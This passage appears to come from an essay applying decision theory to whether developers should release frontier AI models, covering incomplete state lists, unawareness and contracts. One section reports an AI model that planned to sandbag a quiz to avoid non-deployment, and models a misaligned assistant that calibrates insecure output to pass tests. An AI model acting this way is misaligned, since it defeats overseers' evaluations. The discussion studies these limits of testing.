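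A harm that the release itself causes fails the condition on utility, because its size depends on the action. These are the harms that worry people most about frontier models. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". In their framework, a decision-maker cannot be certain that she has overlooked something, but she can infer from experience that her list of states is probably incomplete. They suggest she might then supplement expected utility with a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

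### What a state would have to contain

For a frontier model, a full description of the state would cover at least the model's abilities, its dispositions (what it tends to do with those abilities), its behaviour under test, the people who will use it and the defences against misuse. Each of these raises at least one yes-or-no question. Can the model give effective help with a pathogen? Does it ever pursue harmful aims unprompted? Does it behave in tests as it does in use? Will anyone with the skill and the wish to misuse it get access? Would existing defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stop that person? These five questions give 32 possible states, and each relevant yes-or-no question that nobody thought to ask doubles that number.

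The questions about users and defences raise a further difficulty because their answers depend on what the developer does. Release attracts attackers and may also prompt governments and companies to build defences. Savage's theory requires that the action not affect which state is true. In the following table (again with invented figures), the action does affect it.

| Action | Someone attacks with the help of AI | Nobody does |
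|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Delay | 1,010 | 10 |

Release has the smaller loss in both columns, so it dominates delay. But if releasing the model raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 3%, the expected loss is 30 for release and 20 for delay. Choosing by dominance is a mistake here because the developer's choice changes how likely each column is.

Putting the effects of the actions into the states can repair the table. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, follow earlier theorists in defining a state as a function that gives the consequence of every available action. With two actions and two consequences there are four states: an attack happens whatever the developer does, only after release, only after delay, or not at all. The developer's choice can't change which of these is true. An attack might happen only after delay if the delay sends users to a less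 careful rival. If the first state has a probability of 1%, the second 2% and the last 97%, the expected losses are again 30 and 20, and release no longer dominates.

This repair can require many states, because their number is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of actions. Three actions and four consequences make 64 states. As with regret, the probabilities are also hard to learn, because the developer sees only what follows the action it took. The developer also still has to list the consequences, so it could overlook one of those instead of a state.

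### A model that reacts to being tested

The safety test in the first section passed 20% of dangerous models, regardless of how the developer planned to use the result. Assuming a fixed rate is reasonable when testing a metal beam or a blood sample, but it may not be when testing an AI model, if the model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

This doesn't require consciousness or even a plan. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. It also reproduces the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an early 2025 Anthropic model, during a biology quiz whose instructions implied that a high score would prevent deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, but submitted correct ones after inferring that the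 quiz might be a test of its honesty.

In their formal model, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it finds no deliberately insecure code, deploys the assistant for 10,000 tasks. Before testing, the assistant is equally likely to be aligned (it aims to write secure code) or misaligned (it prefers to write insecure code once deployed).

In the naive case, a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, both in tests and in real use. It would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. In the strategic cases, the assistant chooses the rate that best serves its aims given the company's plan. If it can always tell tests from real use, a clean record is no evidence of how it will behave after release. If it can never tell them apart, and secure code is worth no more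 to it than not being deployed, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code in about ten of the 10,000 real tasks. In some intermediate cases, running more tests does not change the chance of catching it.

When the assistant can't recognise tests, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to only about 27%. A misaligned assistant that passed would do harm in about ten tasks, compared with about 100 in the naive case. If the company doubled the number of tests, it would do harm in about five, but its chance of passing would stay near 37%. So the loss from releasing a misaligned assistant depends on the testing plan, whereas Wald's L(s, a) depends only on the state and the action.

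The company could again make the state fixed by redefining it, this time as how the assistant would behave under every testing plan the company might adopt. This is sound in theory, but it makes the list of states far longer, and most of the entries would describe behaviour that nobody has observed.

Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations. They warn against concluding that enough tests would make the harm as small as one likes, because a real system might do damage that its evaluators can't recognise, or might sometimes be certain that it isn't being tested. Tests can also mislead when the model has no strategy. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that test results alone can't give a reliable estimate of the risk if the conditions for unsafe behaviour hardly ever arise in testing but are common in use, as with a self-driving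 car rarely tested in snow.

### Split states and new states

A developer who had never thought of strategic behaviour would have left it out of the table without noticing. In Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she is absent-minded or because nobody has thought of it yet. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. The decision-makers chose well, but they didn't consider the climate, so they didn't know one of the best reasons for their choice.

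Awareness can grow by refinement, when a known state splits into several, or by expansion, when a state appears that was not on the list. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, gives the example of a person with a wrapped book who thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. She refines her list if she realises that poems may be in verse or in prose, and expands it if she first hears of short stories. In Karni and Vierø's framework, a new action refines the list and a new consequence expands it. Two actions and two consequences give four states. Adding a third action splits each state in two, making eight, while adding a third consequence instead keeps the original four and adds five.

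Refining a state that already has a probability and a loss can change the decision, depending on where the loss came from. If 1,000 was a true average over all dangerous models, splitting the state changes nothing until the developer can tell the parts apart. It seems more likely that someone chose 1,000 by picturing a typical dangerous model. Suppose nine in ten dangerous models would cause that loss and the tenth would cause a loss of 20,000. The average is then 2,900, and at a 0.5% probability of danger the expected loss from release rises from 5 to 14.5. The developer should now delay, although no probability has changed and the word "dangerous" already covered both kinds of model.

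Expansion is harder, because the table has no earlier entry to correct.

### Should the table have an entry for "something else"?

The obvious remedy is a catch-all, a single entry that covers every possibility not on the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970, but most writers since have rejected it because they see no good way to give it a probability. People assign a probability to a hypothesis by judging how well it fits the evidence, and nobody can judge that for a hypothesis with no content. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. A developer would struggle to say what share of models with an unimagined danger would pass the safety test.

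Steele and Stefánsson share this view. As de Canson reports, they object that the decision-maker "has no idea how to specify" what the catch-all contains. They prefer to define her possibilities relative to what she is currently aware of and to replace the whole list when her awareness grows. Their one concession is a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect their awareness to grow, since they think a person can have good grounds for expecting a surprise even if she can't say what it will be.

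De Canson defends the catch-all by arguing that people can know something about it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who has studied the many abandoned theories can be confident that nobody has formulated the right one. De Canson also argues that it can be just as difficult to assign probabilities to entries on the list. Someone with no training in physics who hears of two candidate theories understands neither of them any better than "some other theory". Similarly, the probability that a given frontier model would help a novice make a pathogen is very hard to estimate, but nobody proposes leaving that possibility out of the table for that reason.

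De Canson's case about probabilities seems stronger. A developer can estimate at least a rough rate from how often earlier releases led to harms nobody had listed. But the catch-all also needs a loss for each action, and her argument doesn't supply one. The recipient of the book can be fairly sure it is something unusual without knowing whether she will enjoy it. De Canson writes only about degrees of belief, and Steele and Stefánsson say they take a person's values as given.

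*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives the unknown a value by adding a consequence called "none of the above" to the list. With two actions and two known consequences, there are then nine states, of which only four are fully describable. A person's choices reveal both how likely she thinks a discovery is and how much utility she attaches to it. Low utility indicates fear of the unknown, and high utility indicates excitement. After a discovery, she may think that less remains unknown, as people did when explorers mapped the earth, or that more does, as they did after the discovery of the structure of DNA.

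So it is possible to write a number in the catch-all's row. The number measures an attitude, though, and it doesn't estimate any harm. An excited board member and a fearful one would enter very different losses for the same release, and both would satisfy the axioms. (Some theorists avoid the difficulty by valuing options or outcomes directly, without a list of states.)

### What carries over when the list grows

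If a developer discovers a new danger, it would be convenient to keep as much of the old table as possible. Karni and Vierø derive a rule for this, which they call reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence eliminates some states and the survivors share out the lost probability in proportion. When awareness grows, states appear, and the old ones give up probability to them in proportion. If E and F are two events on the old list, P₀ the old probabilities and P₁ the new ones, then

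P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F).

Suppose the developer gave a biological danger a probability of 0.3% and a cyber danger 0.2%, and now thinks of a third danger and gives it 1%. The rule shrinks the old figures to 0.297% and 0.198%, still in the ratio of three to two, but it doesn't determine the 1%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's first probabilities either. This is a fair answer to a Bayesian critic, but it doesn't help the developer choose a figure.

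For losses, they assume that a person's ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same when she learns of new ones. The old utilities therefore carry over, so the 1,000 and the 10 remain in the table. The theory does not determine the loss from the new danger.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, argues that utilities have to be revised too. In his theory, the utilities of outcomes that a discovery doesn't affect can only be multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant. A developer who learns of a far worse danger could therefore shrink all its old losses by the same factor. The loss ratio is a ratio of differences between losses, so it would remain 100.

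This rules out the common practice of scoring harms by rank. Suppose a safety team scores no harm as 1, minor harm as 2 and severe harm as 3. The step from none to severe is then twice the step from none to minor. If the team later adds moderate harm between minor and severe, severe becomes 4 and the step from none to severe is three times the step from none to minor. The relative badness of severe harm has increased by half because the team added another harm to the list. Dietrich gives a similar example, using ranked intervals of numbers, to show how his rule can fail.

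Dietrich's rule applies only to outcomes that keep their old description. When an outcome splits, or two merge, a person can obey all of Dietrich's rules and still value the merged outcome above both of its parts. Dietrich notes that a fully classical agent would value the merged outcome at a weighted average of its parts' values, but he doubts that someone with limited awareness could, because she would have to value details she hasn't thought of.

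Reverse Bayesianism is disputed. De Canson reports that Carr, Mahtani, Pettigrew, and Steele and Stefánsson reject it, while Bradley, Roussos and others defend it. The release decision shows one reason for doubt. Suppose a model has passed the safety test and the developer puts the probability of danger at 0.5%, assuming that only 20% of dangerous models pass. The developer then considers for the first time that some models behave well only under test, and concludes that 80% of dangerous models would pass. The odds of danger should quadruple, which raises the probability to about 2%, above the 1% limit for release. The ratio between the probabilities of "dangerous" and "acceptable" has changed, even though both states were on the old list.

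A defender could reply that the developer should apply the rule to its probabilities from before the test and then update on the result. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for this by separating the expansion of awareness from the ordinary updating that may accompany it. The reply is sound, but it requires the developer to go back to its earlier probabilities and work out again what all of its evidence showed, rather than just add a new state to its latest figures.

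Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to cases where discovering a new consequence also removes states, because it rules out something the person had thought possible. Other extensions cover people who expect to be surprised. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models someone who samples objects and may at any time draw one of a kind she has never seen. Her position is closer to that of a developer with a history of past releases.

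### One unlisted state in the release decision

For the model with a 0.5% probability of danger, release has an expected loss of 5 and delay has an expected loss of about 10, so the developer should release. Now suppose the developer's list omits one state, in which release causes a loss of 100,000 and delay causes none. Let the probability of this state be q, and let the probabilities of the two listed states shrink by the same factor, as in reverse Bayesianism.

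| Probability of the unlisted state | Expected loss of release | Expected loss of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.0 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10.0 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 105.0 | 9.94 |

The choice reverses once q passes about 1 in 20,000. The general condition is that q times the extra loss from release must exceed the margin between the listed actions, which here is about 5. If the unlisted loss were 1,000,000, a probability of 1 in 200,000 would be enough. (If the loss had no upper limit, no positive probability would be small enough to ignore.)

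In *Grappling with Ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) reach a similar rule by studying "consequential amazing developments", their term for large events that the decision-maker has not contemplated. Examples include the collapse of the Soviet Union and the discovery that a trusted business partner has been selling secrets. In their view, ignorance matters when the estimated likelihood of such events times their expected size is substantial. They admit that base rates are extremely difficult to estimate, because few such events occur and they are usually unique.

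The developer only has to judge whether the unlisted state's probability times its loss is above or below 5, which doesn't require exact figures. If the listed margin were 5,000, it could probably dismiss the unlisted state and be right. But with a margin of 5, it would have to know that the probability of an unimagined catastrophe is less than 1 in 20,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show this.

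### Do the unlisted states cancel out?

There is an argument that the developer can ignore unlisted states. Release might be a disaster in one such state, but delay might be a disaster in another, for example because the model would have found a treatment for a coming epidemic. With no reason to think either state more likely, the developer should treat them as equally likely. They then affect the expected losses of release and delay equally, so the choice depends only on the listed states.

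The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a very demanding assumption. If both disasters involve a loss of 100,000, the listed states determine the decision only if the disasters' probabilities differ by less than about 1 in 20,000. If each probability is around 1%, the two must match to within half a percent of that 1%. Having no reason to think the probabilities differ is a much weaker position than having a reason to think they are nearly equal.

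There may also be evidence that the unlisted effects of the options differ. Steele and Stefánsson describe the decision to release a moth in Australia in the 1920s to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A planner who considered only whether the moth would eat the cactus would have missed the possibility that the moth might become a pest. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but some later introductions of this kind ended badly. A planner today who knew that record would be foolish to assume that the unlisted effects of releasing an organism match those of waiting. It is debatable whether AI releases resemble releases of organisms, and AI releases have a good record by comparison so far. But a track record can be a reason to expect the catch-all to favor one option over another, as de Canson's examples also suggest.

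The two actions also differ in how easily the developer can reverse them. If a delay turns out to have unforeseen bad effects, the developer can end it. It can also withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. So even if good and bad surprises were equally likely, their effects on the loss might differ in size.

Cancellation also depends on the Bayes criterion. Under minimax regret, once the table contains an unlisted disaster for each action, both actions have a maximum regret of 100,000, so they tie whatever the listed losses are. A developer that prefers minimax regret out of distrust for probabilities would therefore have to leave unlisted states out of the table or find a reason to think one disaster worse than the other.

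A more careful defence of ignoring unlisted states assumes, instead of symmetry, that the difference between any two actions is usually modest, perhaps no greater than what one person experiences in a lifetime. Vague arguments about enormous effects should then hardly change anyone's estimate, while solid evidence, such as a measured fall in deaths from a disease, should change it a lot. This prevents people from controlling the decision by inventing a frightening or wonderful scenario. The approach is reasonable for most choices, but when the choice is whether to release a frontier model, people disagree about precisely how large the effects could be. A developer who assumes they are modest has settled that question before examining it.

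Roy and Zeckhauser suggest a quick scan for situations where surprises are likely, and more thought where the scan finds one, rather than ignoring surprises or giving in to them. Some surprises are "deep", meaning that nobody could have contemplated them, but others are possibilities that people could have found with effort, or overlooked because of wishful thinking. People can add these to the list of states by making that effort, and then assign each a loss.

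For the deep ones, they advise changes that make surprises less likely or less harmful. A developer can make such changes without knowing what the surprise would be. Suppose the developer restricts the model to vetted users, with the losses of 100 and 4 from the previous section. If an unlisted disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected losses of release and delay are 105 and 9.94, as in the table. Restriction has a lower expected loss than either if the disaster would cause a loss below about 5,500 among vetted users, compared with 100,000 after a full release.

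## Can a loss be attached to outcomes or options instead of states?

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses the example of a commuter choosing between two routes to work to show when unforeseen possibilities are harmless. The commuter doesn't think of every building site or ambulance that could delay her, but this makes no difference if she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. A developer with equally good estimates of what would follow from release and from delay wouldn't need a complete list of states, or a catch-all to complete it. Economists have developed several ways to avoid needing the full list by attaching values to outcomes or options instead.

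### Pricing the outcome, whatever causes it

The simplest way to attach losses to outcomes is to sort the outcomes into severity classes by deaths or damage and give each class a loss. For example, the developer might assign 0 to no serious harm, 10 to a needless delay, 1,000 to a severe harm (around a thousand deaths) and 100,000 to a catastrophe (a hundred thousand deaths or more).

Very different states then fall into the same class. A novice might use the model to make a pathogen that kills a thousand people. Criminals might use it to shut down a power grid in January, causing a thousand people to die of cold. Hospitals might rely on it for a year before anyone notices that its drug doses are slightly wrong, by which time a thousand patients have died. All three have a loss of 1,000, and so does any way of killing a thousand people that nobody has imagined. Severity classes therefore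 supply a loss for unimagined harms, which de Canson's defence of the catch-all didn't do.

Outcome classes also save work. Ten yes-or-no facts and three actions required 2,047 independent numbers when each state had its own losses. Four classes require only two once the developer has chosen a zero and a unit, though the developer still has to say which class each action leads to in each state. The top class is the hardest to assign a loss to because it has no upper limit. "A hundred thousand deaths or more" includes the death of everyone, so a loss of 100,000 is a fair average only if much worse outcomes are very unlikely.

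The commuter can also ignore causes when she estimates probabilities, because her average over hundreds of trips includes every delay, foreseen or not. A developer has no such record for severe harms. Suppose it has released 50 models and none has caused one. If the true rate were 5.8% per release, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no severe harm in 50 releases. To lower that 5.8% to 1%, roughly the limit for release in the earlier example, the developer would need about 300 harmless releases. It would need about 60,000 to reach 1 in 20,000, the probability at which an unlisted catastrophe reversed the decision. The record may also be a poor guide to the next model, which will probably be more capable than any in it.

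So the developer has to estimate the probability of a severe harm from its possible causes. For a pathogen, this means answering the earlier questions about the model's abilities, its users and the defences against misuse. Any cause the developer overlooks is left out of the estimate, just as it was left out of the list of states.

The interpretation of a test result also depends on the possible causes of harm. Suppose two developers each think there is a 2% chance that releasing their model would cause a severe harm. The first attributes 1.8 percentage points of this risk to biology and 0.2 to cyberattacks, and the second does the reverse. Each has a biology test that passes 20% of biologically dangerous models and 90% of all others. If both models pass, the probability of severe harm falls to about 0.6% for the first developer but only to about 1.8% for the second. If the limit on this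 probability is about 1%, the first should release and the second should delay, although they started with the same classes, losses and class probabilities.

Severity classes therefore make it easier to value harms, but hardly any easier to predict them.

### Foreseeing payoffs without foreseeing events

Economists often say that real contracts are vague because the parties can't foresee or describe everything that might happen. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that the parties can usually do as well as if they had described every physical possibility, provided they can foresee their possible payoffs and the probability of each. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives an informal version of the argument, which works roughly as follows.

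Suppose a hospital orders a diagnostic model that a developer will build over the next year. Nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. On delivery, both sides will know what it is worth to the hospital and what it costs the developer to supply, but no court could check these figures.

The hospital and the developer begin with a contract that mentions only payoffs. They number the possible products without describing them, and write down what each product might be worth to the hospital and cost the developer. The contract specifies which payoffs to bring about in each case. Once the model exists and both sides can see what it does, they match the real products to the numbers.

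The contract also has to give them a reason to do this honestly. If the price rises with the model's value, a hospital that values it at 100 would like to report 60, so the contract lets the developer challenge the hospital's figure. A challenged hospital pays a fine and must then choose between buying the model for 80 and buying nothing. A hospital that valued the model at 60 would buy nothing, but one that values it at 100 does better to buy, which reveals that it lied. If the hospital was honest and declines, the developer keeps the fine but pays a penalty twice as large for the false challenge. With large enough fines, both sides report honestly and nobody challenges. Maskin and Tirole also show that the parties can usually skip the procedure. One of them proposes a single action, and the other accepts because the full procedure would give the same result.

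Critics objected that the parties would renegotiate the fines. The double fine must go to an outsider, because if the hospital received it, the hospital could gain by making a valid challenge fail. But both sides would rather rewrite the contract at the last moment and share the money than give it away, so the hospital would still profit from a failed challenge.

Segal, in *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), studied parties who can't commit not to renegotiate, when only one of n possible trades will turn out to be efficient. As n grows, the outcome of any long-term contract that relies on the parties' reports approaches what they would get if they couldn't contract on the trade in advance. Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), also replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model intended to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin, both models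 contain so many possible states that a procedure like his makes the parties no better off than they would be without a contract.

His answer relies on the developer's risk aversion. A failed challenge could lead to a coin toss, after which the developer either pays the hospital a huge sum or receives the same sum from it. The average payment is zero, so a hospital that is indifferent to risk gains nothing by making a valid challenge fail. A developer that dislikes risk still has a strong reason not to make a false challenge. Maskin and Tirole add that the parties could register the contract publicly and include a large penalty that either can collect by reporting a second, secret contract. They admit that renegotiation is common in practice, but say that nobody has a good theory of why rational parties would allow it.

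Maskin and Tirole assume, like the models they criticise, that the parties foresee their payoffs. For the release decision, this assumption matters more than the dispute. Maskin conceded that such foresight may be too much to expect of real people, and Dekel and colleagues, in their survey, called the assumption inappropriate for truly unforeseen contingencies.

A frontier developer can probably forecast its revenue and the cost of a delay, so the 10 in the table may satisfy the assumption. The losses from a dangerous release don't satisfy it, because foreseeing them requires a probability for a loss of 100,000. The theorem assumes that the parties already have this probability, but the developer can't supply it.

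The hospital and the developer settle on a trade after they have seen the state, whereas a developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows what the model will do in the world. Most of the people who would bear the loss from a bad release are also not party to any contract.

Maskin and Tirole also point out an exception that applies even when the parties foresee every payoff. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker who made it tried hard and red if he didn't. Paying only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly, but the parties have to think of this in advance. Neither side cares about the colour itself, so no procedure of challenges can make them reveal it afterwards. A government that wanted to reward a developer for careful testing would have the same difficulty. It would have to describe careful testing beforehand, because a careful developer and a lucky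 one may both end up with a harmless release.

### Reading the states off a choice of options

Karni and Vierø build states out of actions and consequences, as Peter Fishburn had suggested in 1970. If the developer is choosing among three actions with four possible losses, this produces 64 states. To apply Savage's theorem to them, the developer would need preferences over every way of attaching one of the four losses to each state, and there are 4⁶⁴ of these, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Dekel and colleagues object that nobody could observe choices among such artificial options.

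In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how to derive the states from choices that people might really make. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, like someone booking a restaurant months ahead. If she knew exactly what she would want to eat, she would value a menu only for its best dish. If she prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them, she must think she might want either. We can therefore infer from her choice of menu that she has possibilities in mind, even ones she may not be able to describe.

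Kreps showed that, under weak conditions, a person ranks menus as if she were using the formula

V(menu) = Σ max U(b, s), summed over subjective states s,

where max means the highest utility that any item b on the menu offers in state s. A subjective state is simply one way her later preferences might turn out. It comes from her choices, and nobody has to list it in advance.

Suppose a board decides in March which options to keep open for a decision in September. Its preferences, from best to worst, are as follows.

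| Menu | Value |
|---|---|
| Release, restrict, delay | 16 |
| Release, delay | 16 |
| Release, restrict | 15 |
| Restrict, delay | 14 |
| Restrict | 13 |
| Release | 10 |
| Delay | 9 |

An observer would see only how the board ranks sets of options. The board would rather keep both release and delay available than commit to either, so it acts as if there were at least two states, one in which it would want to release and one in which it would want to delay. It gains nothing from adding restriction to these two options, so it sees no state in which restriction would be better than both, even though restriction is the option it would choose if it had to commit to one. Two subjective states are enough to explain the whole ranking.

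| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 0 |
| Restrict | 8 | 5 |
| Delay | 3 | 6 |

The menu of restriction and delay, for instance, is worth 8 + 6 = 14, and nobody has had to say what state 2 is. It could be a biological danger or something no board member can name.

Different sets of Kreps's states can fit the same choices, which is a serious weakness. Suppose another board simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Sets A and B below both produce that ranking.

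| Option | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Restrict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by allowing lotteries on the menu. For example, a menu might offer either release or a coin toss between restriction and delay. Adding a coin toss between release and restriction is worthless with the states in A, but with those in B it raises the value of the menu from 4.5 to 5, because the new toss is the best item in state B2. So whether a board values the extra coin toss shows which set of states it is acting on.

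They proved that the subjective states are essentially unique if the later preferences follow expected utility. Such a representation exists under mild conditions, mainly that the board doesn't care whether it can also pick from a menu at random. In a correction to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) strengthened the axioms behind two of the paper's three representations.

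Their theory also covers a board that prefers fewer options. In March it might choose a menu that offers only delay over one that offers both release and delay, because it expects commercial pressure in September to push it into a release it now thinks unwise. The theory represents this with a state whose later utility is subtracted from the menu's value.

All of this assumes that the board's preferences are settled. The method derives the states from the board's ranking, so the board must already know, for instance, that it would rather keep release and restriction open than restriction and delay. Three options give it only seven menus to rank, but adding lotteries gives it infinitely many. A board that is unsure how much it minds a dangerous release can't find out from the derived table, because its answer was one of the inputs. A danger that nobody on the board has thought of affects the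 ranking only if the members are generally wary and want to keep their options open for that reason.

The derived numbers don't separate losses from probabilities either. Doubling the probability of a state has the same effect on the sum as doubling everything at stake in it. The 6 for delay in state 2 might stand for a likely but moderate danger or for an unlikely catastrophe, and anyone trying to reduce the danger would need to know which. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the person foresees the subjective states or only behaves as if she did.

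### Adjusting known outcomes for what may be missing

A developer that suspects its list of states is too coarse may still have some idea of how well or badly things could go. In a theory by Paolo Ghirardato, described in a survey by Dekel and colleagues, a person can assign an action a set of possible outcomes in a given state instead of a single one. She values the set at a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, and the weight on the worst measures her pessimism.

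Suppose release could lead to any loss from 0 to 1,000 and delay has a loss of 10. The developer should then release only if the weight it puts on the worst outcome is below 1%. This weight affects the decision much as a probability of danger would, but the developer sets it by temperament rather than from evidence.

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) objects that theories of this kind ignore what people do know. If a 30% cut in greenhouse gas emissions and a 50% cut could each lead to almost any economic outcome, both policies have the same set of outcomes, and the theory must rank them equally. But someone who learned that the climate is very sensitive to these gases would surely prefer the larger cut.

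Their own theory is for people who are "consciously unaware", who believe their list leaves something out but can't say what. One of their examples is an oil trader who can think of two relevant states, war and peace in the Middle East, and knows that neither determines the price of oil. She might prefer to bet on a roulette wheel, because she can list all its possible outcomes. If she prefers roulette both when betting that some price will occur and when betting that it won't, no single set of probabilities can explain her choices.

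In Walker and Dietz's representation, the value of action *a* is

V(a) = Σ π(s) × u(Eₛ[φ(xₐ)]), summed over the listed states s.

Here π(s) is the probability of state s, and xₐ is the consequence of the action, measured so that a loss of 10 is −10. The person may think several consequences are possible even in a single state, and Eₛ averages over them using her probabilities for that state. She first applies the function φ to each consequence and averages the results within each state. She then applies the function u to each state's average and averages across the states. Both functions are increasing, so better consequences always get higher values.

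The shape of φ gives her attitude to what she may have missed. Walker and Dietz call a person ignorance averse if she prefers an action she understands to one she understands less well with the same expected payoff. They prove that, in their representation, this holds exactly when φ is concave, that is, when

φ(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(y)

for any two consequences x and y and any λ between 0 and 1. In words, the value of an average consequence is at least the average of the values.

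Suppose two release plans each have an even chance of a loss of 20 and an even chance of no loss. Under plan A, the developer knows that the loss occurs if and only if the model has a particular flaw. Under plan B, the loss is equally likely whether or not the model has the flaw, for reasons the developer can't name. Let φ(x) = −x², which is concave and increasing for losses, and choose u so that the developer is neutral towards risks it understands. Plan A is then as bad as a certain loss of 10, while plan B is as bad as a certain loss of about 14. Standard expected utility would treat the plans as equal.

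The same φ can reverse the release decision. Suppose the developer's only listed state is "the model passed every test". Within that state, the developer thinks release has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 for some reason it hasn't thought of, and delay is certain to cause a loss of 10. The expected loss from release is 5, so a developer with no aversion to ignorance should release. With φ(x) = −x², release is as bad as a certain loss of about 71, so the developer should delay.

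The developer can express caution about unknown causes without inventing a state for them, which is a real advantage. Walker and Dietz also extend the theory so that φ can vary with the source of the uncertainty. A team of biologists, for example, might mind unexplained biological outcomes less than unexplained outcomes in computer security.

However, the theory requires the person to know the range of possible consequences, and that range must be bounded. Walker and Dietz think this is a fair assumption for many investment and policy decisions, in which the consequences are sums of money. It is much less plausible for decisions about a frontier model.

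Suppose the developer widens the range to include a loss of 100,000 with probability 1 in 100,000. The expected loss from release rises only from 5 to 6, but with φ(x) = −x² the equivalent certain loss rises from about 71 to about 324. A developer averse to ignorance therefore depends even more on having thought of the worst outcome and given it a sensible probability.

Walker and Dietz also require the listed states to cover every possibility, though they consider this easy because a person can always add "none of the above". Their method of measuring φ is harder to defend as practical advice. It relies on a person's choices among hypothetical bets on payoffs, and they acknowledge that such a test would probably be infeasible in most settings.

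### Which parts of the requirement are left

Under Wald's framework, the developer must list the states and give a loss for every action in each of them. Each of these proposals removes a different part of that work.

| Proposal | What the developer no longer has to do | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Severity classes | Value each state separately | The probability of each class, which requires an account of causes |
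| Maskin and Tirole | Describe the physical states in advance | Every possible payoff and its probability |
| Kreps, and Dekel and colleagues | List any states | A settled ranking of menus |
| Walker and Dietz | List states finely enough to determine each outcome | The range of consequences, their probabilities and an attitude to ignorance |

Svetlova and van Elst (2014) noted in their review, *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, that economists had mostly worked on unknown probabilities and unknown states. They asked whether it was right to presume that people know their actions and the consequences. The largest possible consequences of a frontier model are among the things its developers know least about. Even if a developer can list them, someone still has to decide how bad each would be.

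## What if people disagree about how bad the outcomes are?

Two people can disagree about releasing a model because they expect different outcomes or because they disagree about how bad the same outcomes would be. Suppose one board member puts the probability of danger at 0.5% and thinks a bad release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. She would accept a probability of up to about 1%, so she votes for release. A second member uses the same ratio but puts the probability at 5%, so he votes for delay. A third agrees with the first about the probability but thinks a bad release is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. Her limit is about 0.1%, so she also votes for delay.

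Evidence affects the two votes for delay differently. More test results could bring the first two members to the same probability, and then they would agree. Very reassuring results could also change the third member's vote, but at the next release she would again demand about ten times as much reassurance as the others.

Much of the dispute about the ratio is about whose lives count. The philosopher Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose, as he hopes, that AI far more capable than people could prevent nearly all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean about 62 million preventable deaths, and extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the loss ratio would be about 130, not far from the 100 in the release example. This counts only people alive now. If someone also counts 100 times as many future people,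 the ratio is about 13,000, and the limit for release falls from about 0.8% to less than 0.01%.

Bostrom calls the first view person-affecting and the second impersonal. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations would justify preventing catastrophes even when that required extreme sacrifices from people now. They don't think democratic governments can use this argument. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risk.

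Measuring harm to people alive today also involves value judgements. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that the word "risk" carries judgements about whose interests matter most. A regulator has to decide who is at risk, and how much risk is tolerable, before it can sort AI systems into categories.

### Trading growth against extinction

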